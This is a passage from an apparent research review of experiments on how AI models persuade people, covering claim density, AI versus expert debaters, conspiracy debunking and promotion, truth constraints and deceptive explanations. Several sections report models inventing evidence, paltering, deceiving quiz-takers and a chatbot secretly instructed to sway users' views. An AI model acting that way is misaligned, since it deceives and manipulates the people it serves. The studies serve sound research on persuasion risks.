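Researchers can adjust statistically for the style of messages that already exist. On Chatbot Arena, people vote on which of two AI models gave the better answer. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added length and formatting to the calculation that turns votes into rankings, to estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and amount of formatting. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

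Li and colleagues warn that longer answers may also be better. Explaining its reasoning step by step makes a model's answer longer, so adjusting for length can take away some of the credit the model deserves for the explanation.

Writers also choose their style to suit the occasion. *ARGUS* (2026) reports that a one-unit increase in a storytelling score raises the odds that a comment persuades someone by about 57%, after adjusting for its length and for differences between authors. But people may tell stories on topics where minds are easier to change, which would make storytelling look more persuasive than it is.

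Random assignment deals with this problem only for the features researchers assign. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly told AI models to use one of eight persuasion strategies, then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.76, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The experiment shows the effect of the instructions, but it doesn't prove that extra claims caused the extra persuasion, because an instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone or make its points more relevant. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning the number of claims.

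Adjusting for claim count afterwards can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose half the residents are curious and half aren't. After talking to an AI model, the curious residents average 70 out of 100 in support for closing the bridge and the others average 40, whether the model is friendly or formal. Both versions therefore average 55, and friendliness has no effect. But curious residents ask the friendly model more questions, so it makes many claims to them, while all the other conversations contain few claims. If the researcher compares only conversations with few claims, the friendly model's average is 40 because its curious residents are excluded, while the formal model's average is still 55. Friendliness now appears to reduce support by 15 points.

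Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that adjusting for anything the treatment could have caused, or dropping participants because of it, can bias the result in any direction and by any amount. This is another reason not to leave out refusals. Montgomery and colleagues found one or both practices in 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals.

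Adjusting for something measured before the experiment, such as curiosity, avoids this bias. But measuring it first may change how people react, as Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. For example, a resident who has just filled in a questionnaire about her curiosity may ask more questions than usual.

### Scoring each text twice

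Researchers can leave messages as they are, measure how far each one moves people, and have separate judges score its reasoning. The campaign's flyer moves residents by 9 points and its memo by 8, so the flyer would rank slightly higher on a persuasion test alone. If the judges gave the flyer 2 out of 10 for reasoning and the memo 9, researchers would know that the two messages succeed in very different ways. But they wouldn't know how much of the memo's effect came from its reasoning, because nobody tested the memo without that reasoning.

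The two scales can also rank persuaders differently, as they did in the debates that Robinson and colleagues studied. When scores are noisy, some of this disagreement will be due to chance. If half the variation in each set of scores is random noise, the two sets will correlate at only about 0.5 even if they measure the same thing. Researchers need to know how consistent each scale is before they conclude that the most persuasive debaters and the best reasoners are different.

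Style can also affect the judges' scores for reasoning, which would make the two scales look more alike than they should. Crowd workers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. Researchers can check for this by planting faults in the texts. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, created deliberately flawed answers, some with factual errors, and had people and AI models compare them. A researcher could likewise change both the letter and the memo to say that all six girders have rusted through, and give the judges the engineer's report. If the judges catch the error in the memo but miss it in the letter, their scores for reasoning partly reflect style.

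## What makes conversational AI persuasive?

AI models seem to change people's minds in conversation mainly by giving them a lot of information. Three sets of experiments from 2025 and 2026 support this, but it is less clear why information works. Listeners might be weighing the reasons or just be impressed by how many there are.

### Eight ways to argue

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models. The experiments had 76,977 participants, but only 42,357 different people, because some took part more than once. The models argued for 707 different positions. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the control group had no persuasive conversation.

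Of the eight instructions that the researchers assigned at random, the basic one was just to be as persuasive as possible. The others told the model to:

- present facts and evidence
- tell stories
- appeal to the person's moral values
- show that other people agree
- draw out the person's views before arguing, which campaigners call deep canvassing
- use techniques from debates in the British Parliament
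- choose freely among all these strategies.

The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The next best strategy beat the basic instruction by only 1.4 points, and moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these strategies may work better for human persuaders, for example if people find AI less empathetic.

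The researchers then measured *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to count the claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. As a persuader, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

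Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between a strategy's claim density and its persuasive effect. The interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99), partly because they compared only eight strategies. On average, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. By comparison, training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, and giving it personal information about the participant added 0.4.

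Newer models may make more claims without any special training. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message from a newer model, nearly three times the average of 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the 2025 average also includes strategies that produced few claims, which lowers it.

### Training for persuasion, and what it cost

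Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Two open-source Llama models had an effect of 7.3 points without this method, which added another 2.3 points. The smaller Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

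Claim density explains little of this gain. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.3 of the 2.3 points. The reward model may have selected more persuasive claims, or replies that were better in some other way.

The researchers measured accuracy by having an AI model with web search rate every claim from 0 to 100, and counted claims above 50 as accurate. By this standard, 81% of all claims were accurate. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

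| Change | Persuasive effect, in points | Share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on transcripts of persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The instruction to use facts and evidence also lowered the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Training on successful conversations, shown in the second row of the table, was an exception. It made the Llama models more accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

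The researchers also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is about 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about 5 and 1.

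The inaccurate claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. A model that has to produce many facts may run out of ones it can recall reliably and start making mistakes. A Llama model told to make things up was no more persuasive than when it was simply told to use information, but this was a weak test of whether falsehoods help because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Stronger evidence is that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

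### AI against debaters and canvassers

Until recently, AI models did not seem to be more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies from before June 2025 and found an average difference of only 0.02 standard deviations, although the results varied a lot between studies.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants discussed British policy issues by text without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers told the models to use facts and evidence because that had worked best in 2025. The table shows the results in percentage points.

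| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

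The AI wrote much faster than the debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while theirs averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI also made fewer claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

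Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If people had ignored false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. With 13 groups, some of the difference could be chance, especially because persuaders who make more claims usually also make a larger number of accurate ones.

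People also barely noticed inaccuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and the answers correlated at only 0.05 with the share of inaccurate claims. Participants who read more inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as those who read fewer. So a persuader gained little from being accurate, at least within a single conversation.

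But claim density can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made about 4.6 afterwards. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or made up for having fewer in some other way. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims across all conditions, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

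### Removing parts of a debunking conversation

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one part of a conversation at a time to find out which parts make AI persuasive. In their first experiment, 1,290 US adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why they believed it. GPT-4 summarized each belief in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then tried to talk them out of the belief over three rounds of conversation, and they rated the sentence again.

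| Version | What the researchers changed | Drop in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | They told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them | 11.6 |
| Concise | They told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Adversarial | They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Overt | They warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
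| Abstracted Summary | They left the participant's own evidence out of the summary | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | They asked for the first rating before participants gave their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
| No Facts | They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the No Facts version was clearly less effective than the baseline, by about 7 points. Belief still fell by 3.8 points with that version, but this may overstate its effect because the experiment had no control group. In a second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

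The other changes made no detectable difference, but each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect. In the Just-the-Facts version, the AI did much less to build rapport and was about as persuasive as before. This suggests that rapport is not essential, although it could still add a few points.

The No Facts result is also hard to attribute to the lack of facts alone, because the instructions banned counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and any other appeal to reason. The AI told more stories instead, and 91% of its opening messages asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. The result shows that evidence and reasoning together matter a great deal, but it can't separate the effect of specific facts from the effect of the arguments built on them.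 Some of the drop in persuasion may even have come from the stories and appeals that replaced them.

The Concise version is the most useful test of claim density. In it, the AI used about half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. If each claim added 0.30 points, as in the 2025 political experiments, the shorter conversations should have been about 2.6 points less persuasive. They were instead an estimated 2.7 points more persuasive, with an interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. The figure of 0.30 may not apply to conspiracy theories, and the two teams counted claims differently. But the result fits Costello and colleagues' suggestion that finding the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount.

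In the second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, some participants read a single message that addressed their reasons for believing the theory. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation. Allowing for the control group, the message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. In the 2025 political experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with it. So exchanging messages seems to add to the effect, but most of the effect doesn't depend on it.

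The AI in these experiments argued against conspiracy theories, most of which are contradicted by good evidence. A persuader arguing for a conspiracy theory would have fewer true facts to draw on, and other experiments test how persuasive AI is in that case.

### Why would more claims be more persuasive?

Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list of claims may be more likely to include one that a particular listener finds convincing. Or listeners may treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, as people sometimes did in older experiments on the number of arguments.

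Suppose an AI model makes 30 claims to a resident who wants to keep the old bridge open because ambulances use it. On the first explanation, each fact about rust, buses and repair costs makes her slightly more favourable to closing it. On the second, 29 of the claims have no effect, but she changes her mind when she learns that the town can station an ambulance on the east bank. On the third, she understands few of the claims but assumes that anyone with 30 facts must have a good case.

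Under the first two explanations, she responds to what the claims say. If the claims are true and the model hasn't left out others that point the other way, she may be right to change her mind. Under the third, 30 facts about the history of bridge tolls might have persuaded her just as well.

Average results can't easily tell them apart, because all three can produce the same pattern. Suppose that each claim has a 9% chance of being the one a listener needs, and that hearing it moves the listener by 14 points. The average effect of 12 claims would be

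14 × (1 − 0.91¹²) ≈ 9.5 points,

and the average effect of 37 claims would be

14 × (1 − 0.91³⁷) ≈ 13.6 points.

These figures are close to the roughly 9.7 points that the slowed-down AI achieved with about 12 claims and the roughly 13.8 points that the unrestricted AI achieved with about 37. But the results would look the same if every claim persuaded everyone a little, with later claims adding less than earlier ones, or if longer lists impressed listeners more but they paid less attention to each added claim.

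Other evidence is mixed on whether success depends on finding the right claim for each person. If it does, telling the model in advance why the person holds their view should help. In the 2025 experiments, the personal information often included those reasons, but it added less than half a point. However, the model could learn a person's objections during the conversation anyway. The Concise result favours that idea, since the AI made a third fewer claims with no visible loss of persuasion.

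People's own accounts favour the first two explanations. In the first debunking experiment, those who changed their minds mostly said that facts and logic had persuaded them, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. But people impressed by a long list of facts might say the same thing. The failure to notice false claims doesn't show which explanation is right either, because a careful listener who can't check a claim may be fooled by it as easily as one who is only counting claims.

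A better experiment would randomly assign people to read 30 relevant claims, 30 irrelevant ones, or a single claim that answers their main objection. If people respond to the number of claims, both long lists should persuade them. If each relevant claim adds to the effect, only the relevant list should persuade them well. If people mostly need an answer to one objection, the single claim should do nearly as well as the relevant list. The two lists would have to be equally long and well written.

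### Length, pace and time to object

The experiment with the slowed-down AI doesn't isolate the number of claims either, because the researchers changed the length and speed of its replies together. People talking to the unrestricted AI received almost 300 words at once, and the next 300 as soon as they answered. People talking to the slowed-down version received only 55 words, then had about a minute and a half to think about the conversation. The extra time to come up with objections might have made the AI less persuasive even if it had made the same number of claims.

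The restrictions also changed how people saw the AI, especially as a source of information. People rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, both by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6 or 7 points, and rated the AI 7.5 points more human-like.

Researchers could separate the effects of length and pace by testing long replies that arrive slowly and short replies that arrive at once. The long, slow replies should lose much of their advantage if persuasion depends on how much time people have to object, but keep it if persuasion depends on information.

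Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect did not fade faster than that of the human persuaders. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so this is one piece of evidence that the AI did not succeed by rushing people. After several months, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans', but the human figure is very uncertain and the true share could be higher than the AI's.

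### Do the effects last, and do people act on them?

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In the follow-up to the 2026 experiments, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. So a single conversation with an AI can still have a small effect months later, but most of the change disappears. Nobody has shown whether repeated conversations would stop the effect from fading.

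Providing information also seems to change opinions more than behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, how much people felt they had learned was strongly correlated with how much their attitudes changed (0.85), but not with whether they acted (−0.16). Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting them to sign a petition. Evaluators who measure only opinions could therefore misjudge which strategy is most dangerous.

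A different kind of information may work better for changing behaviour. In their last experiment in 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to explain concretely what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. Participants could then give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. But when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

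All these people had agreed to join a study and discuss a topic the researchers chose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested something closer to everyday use. For eight weeks, 3,160 people used a chatbot that was either ordinary or secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation about basic income moved them by 0.36. The secretly instructed chatbot had to wait for a suitable moment and avoid suspicion, so it could hardly fill a conversation with claims about basic income.

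## Does AI persuade as well for false conclusions as for true ones?

When people are unsure what to believe and an AI model is free to lie, it can move them about as far towards a false conclusion as towards a true one. In experiments with AI persuaders, true conclusions have an advantage only under some conditions, whereas Aristotle thought that true positions were almost always easier to believe.

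### Arguing for and against the same theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 US adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned those who answered between 25 and 75 to an AI model that argued either for or against the theory, then asked for the rating again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the model arguing against a theory was usually arguing for the true conclusion.

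In the first of four studies, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. The instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in a theory rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the model debunked it. The 1.5-point difference could be due to chance, since its interval runs from 4 points in favour of promotion to 1 point in favour of debunking.

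The second study used the standard GPT-4o with 814 people, and the results were similar: 11.9 points for promotion and 12.9 for debunking. The standard safeguards hardly mattered, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

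The studies had no control group because people who discussed an unrelated topic in earlier experiments barely changed their beliefs. But even a small change would affect the comparison between promotion and debunking. If belief would have fallen by 1 point anyway, the measured effect is 1 point too small for promotion and 1 point too large for debunking.

Debunking produced more very large changes than promotion did. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promotion made up the difference with many small changes, perhaps by convincing people that the theory might have some truth to it. The later studies found the same pattern. The scale may partly explain this, because participants started at 55 on average and so had slightly more room to fall than to rise.

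### Did people prefer the less accurate arguments?

In the first study, about 27% of the claims supporting a theory were false, compared with 12% of the claims against it. People still rated the arguments as stronger when the model promoted the theory (4.11 out of 5) than when it argued against it (3.84). They also said the promoting model gave them more new information and was less adversarial. The second study found the same preferences, even though the gap in accuracy was wider.

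This result may have explanations other than a preference for falsehoods. Participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the debunking model had to argue against their suspicions, while the promoting model reinforced them. Invented evidence is also more likely to be new to the listener.

The paper's pooled analysis gives the opposite result. Across all four studies, counting only conversations in which the model argued as instructed, people rated the debunking model 0.23 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of argument strength, informativeness, collaboration and impartiality. Trust in AI was also slightly higher after debunking, whereas in the first study it had risen more after promotion. In their discussion, Costello and colleagues repeat the earlier finding without reconciling it with the pooled one. People therefore sometimes rate misleading arguments above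 accurate ones, but these results don't show that they generally do.

### Can a correction undo the damage?

After the promotion conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and in a new conversation an AI rebutted the false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% confident about the aircraft finished at 10%.

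People who had heard only the case against their theory ended about 12 points below where they started, so being misled and then corrected seems to have left people somewhat more inclined to believe than debunking alone did. The correction also came immediately and included an admission that the first AI had been misleading, neither of which someone misled outside the study would usually get. The result shows that the new beliefs could be changed, but not that they would fade without a correction.

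### Telling the model to be truthful

In the third study, with 818 people, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This *truth constraint* reduced the effect of promotion to 4.6 points, while debunking still moved people by 11.0 points. When the model promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from about 23% to 6%.

Some of the reduction happened because the model stopped doing what it was asked. It failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the promotion conversations, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. We can use this to estimate the effect *x* in the other 85.2%:

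0.852 × *x* − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.55, so *x* ≈ 7.8 points.

Without the constraint, promotion had moved people by 11.9 points. With it, the effect was about 7.4 points smaller. Non-compliance accounts for about 3.3 points of that drop, and the other 4.1 remained even when the model complied. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction "largely" to non-compliance, but on these figures it explains a little under half. The rest suggests that some of the persuasion had come from false claims.

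The model may have complied mainly when a theory had better evidence, which would make promotion look more effective than it is for a typical theory. To allow for this, the researchers compared the compliant promotion conversations with debunking conversations in which the model would also have agreed to promote the theory. Promotion was still 3.1 points less effective, but the interval ran from 0.1 to 6.1, so the advantage for debunking may have been very small.

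The researchers didn't preregister the third study, and they recruited its participants separately from those in the second. The third study's participants were about eleven years younger on average. Random assignment within one study would give a more reliable estimate of the constraint's effect.

### Misleading people with true statements

The remaining 7.8 points are hard to explain without paltering. To suggest that the government sprays chemicals to control behaviour, a model could truthfully say that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and that scientists have proposed spraying particles to cool the planet. Neither fact is good evidence of behaviour control, but a listener who hears them together and isn't told this may start to wonder whether the claim is true. The coating salesman used the same method when he mentioned one favourable study out of ten.

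Under the constraint, the accuracy of the model's individual claims was almost unrelated to the truth of the conclusion they supported. The claims averaged 85.6 out of 100 for accuracy when the model promoted theories and 89.9 when it debunked them, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. A fact-checker who scored only the individual claims would barely have been able to tell promotion from debunking.

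The model still made some false claims, and even one of them could have persuaded people, so true statements may not account for all of the remaining effect. But promotion also had effects of 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three studies in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

Persuaders who are free to lie rarely rely on paltering (misleading people with true statements) alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) classified 3,563 conversations in which people or AI models argued for assigned answers to factual questions. Only 1.4% contained misleading statements but no false ones. A ban on false statements could therefore push models towards relying on paltering alone, which is harder to detect. Human judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature of the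 conversations, with an agreement score of 0.36 compared with 0.48 or more for the others.

Besides choosing which facts to present, someone who misleads with true statements can adjust the order of arguments and the precision of numbers. Earlier research cited in *JANUS* (2026), a study of distortion in factually grounded AI communication, found that both affect how people interpret information.

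### Which models will promote a conspiracy theory?

In the fourth study, 1,272 people each talked to one of four newer models with its normal safeguards in place. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. Three of the models changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. The truth advantage in the table is the effect of debunking minus the effect of promotion, in points.

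| Model | Promotion | Debunking | Truth advantage | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 89% |

Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims of the three models and was the most effective promoter. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result shows that making more false claims doesn't always make a model more persuasive. Gemini's apparent truth advantage is partly due to its being less willing to promote the theory, which it tried to do in 88% of conversations, compared with 97% for Claude and 94% for Grok.

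When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, by contrast, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in about 16%. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, at least when asked directly. GPT-5.2 might still promote them effectively if someone got around its refusals.

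People were more cautious about what they would say in public. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it, though they didn't publish anything. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised the proportion who would share a supporting post by only about 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance, and promotion by Gemini had no detectable effect.

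Even when the models complied, debunking changed what people would share about three times as much as promotion did. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because people worry that sharing something false would hurt their reputation. The difference also appeared among people whose beliefs had not moved in the model's direction, so a change in what people would share can't be inferred from a change in what they believe.

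### Quiz questions with an answer key

A quiz with known answers can measure whether persuasion leaves people better or worse informed. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions on trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts. Some people worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that their partner might not be helpful.

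| Persuader | Correct answers after truthful persuasion | Correct answers after deceptive persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it told the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it deceived. Human persuaders had a smaller effect, 7.8 points in each direction. By this measure, neither Claude nor the human persuaders were more persuasive when telling the truth.

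Claude's deceptive arguments changed accuracy by more points than its truthful ones, but they also had more room to do so, because people on their own got about 70% of answers right and 30% wrong. The truthful arguments gained 12.2 of the 30 points available, or about 41%, while the deceptive arguments took away 15.1 of 70, or about 22%. By that measure, it was easier to lead people to the truth than away from it. Both calculations are valid, but the number of points measures how much damage deception did in this quiz, while the proportion measures how well people resisted it.

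How often people followed the persuader is less informative, because most of them would have chosen the right answer anyway. They chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong, but that gap overstates how much more persuasive Claude was when arguing for the truth. The 88.6% also doesn't match the accuracy of 82.4%, though the two should be equal because following a truthful persuader on a two-option question should mean answering correctly. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference in the main text.

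A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, used some different questions and found a larger imbalance in points. Accuracy started at 75.3%, and truthful persuasion raised it by 8.3 points while deception lowered it by 17.5.

People also became harder for the AI models to deceive as the quiz went on. The rate at which they followed Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, but there was no clear decline for its right answers. DeepSeek showed a similar pattern, while human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the start.

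The quiz takers may have learned to distrust the models after catching them in a mistake. When someone stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they later followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. This difference didn't appear with human persuaders, as it should have if well-informed people were simply harder to persuade.

### Explanations for true and false headlines

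An AI can also mislead people by explaining a false verdict. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated whether 20 news headlines were true, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-3, an older model, then labelled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could change their ratings. Some saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation.

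A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. So people responded to the explanation as well as the label, even though the explanation supported the wrong conclusion.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems that deception is more persuasive. They didn't preregister the comparison. They also measured the size of each change regardless of its direction, and people who already rated a true headline highly had more room to lower their rating after a deceptive explanation than to raise it after an honest one.

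The researchers also judged whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the label followed strictly from it. For a headline saying that a town has closed its bridge, "the council voted to close it and put up barriers this morning" comes close to being valid, while "the bridge is 110 years old" doesn't, even if it is true. When the headline was false, invalid explanations produced belief ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones, about as much as explanations had added. Validity made no significant difference for true headlines.

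People may therefore notice some gaps in reasoning, unlike the students who overlooked the weak evidence for an oral exam. But there were only 28 deceptive explanations, and the researchers sorted them by validity instead of writing matched pairs, so the invalid ones might have been less convincing for other reasons. Even the valid ones supported wrong labels, so false premises could still mislead readers who checked only the logic.

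Experiments like this also depend on a correct answer key. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), included trivia as well as headlines. In one example, its answer key counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so a person who believed that explanation would have become better informed. The 2025 results cover only the headlines.

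### When does the truth have an advantage?

The listener's existing knowledge seems to explain much of the disagreement between these experiments. Jones and colleagues asked people questions about science, logic and probability, recorded how confident they were, and had an adviser argue against some of their answers. When people started out 50% confident, AI advisers succeeded about equally often with true and false answers. When people started out 90% confident, the advisers' estimated success rate was about 17 percentage points higher with true answers than with false ones.

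Confident people were harder to persuade, but nearly all of this effect came from people who were right. When people started with the right answer, the AI's estimated chance of talking them into the wrong one was 82% if they were 50% confident and 60% if they were 90% confident. People who were confident and wrong were only slightly harder to correct than those who were unsure. But confidence by itself offers little protection, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

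This fits the near-equal results for conspiracy theories, because Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure. It also means that a truth advantage measured among well-informed people may not hold for everyone else, and people often ask an AI a question because they don't know the answer.

Conversation may also favor true answers. In one experiment without feedback, AI advisers persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48% when people could discuss the question with them. When people saw only a one-line hint with the answer, the figures were 25% and 32%. Perhaps discussion helps people notice weak arguments. But some advisers were always right and others always wrong, so the difference could also reflect trust built up during earlier questions.

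Arguing for the true answer helped human advisers more clearly than it helped AI. In the last experiment, humans succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. GPT-5's gap between true and false answers was only marginally significant, but the experiment couldn't confirm that it was smaller than the human gap. If skilled persuaders can make almost any answer sound convincing, whether an answer is true may matter less to its persuasiveness as models improve.

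Some of the AI's truth advantage also comes from models admitting that their assigned answer is wrong. Across all four experiments, AI advisers did this in 8% of conversations about false answers and in only one of 1,467 about true ones. All the admissions came from GPT-4.5, which the researchers used in the first three experiments, and GPT-5 made none in its 702 conversations. Models may also argue better for the answer they would have given anyway, which is usually the true one on questions like these. If so, they would argue better for the false answer when they were mistaken.

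Rejecting one false answer didn't make people more careful about the next. In the two experiments where some people never learned the correct answers, those people found an AI that had been wrong four times in a row about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. When people did learn the answers in one experiment, the reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. The quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' study did grow more resistant, but they answered twice as many questions and earned money for correct answers.

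## Does training AI to convince people make it less accurate?

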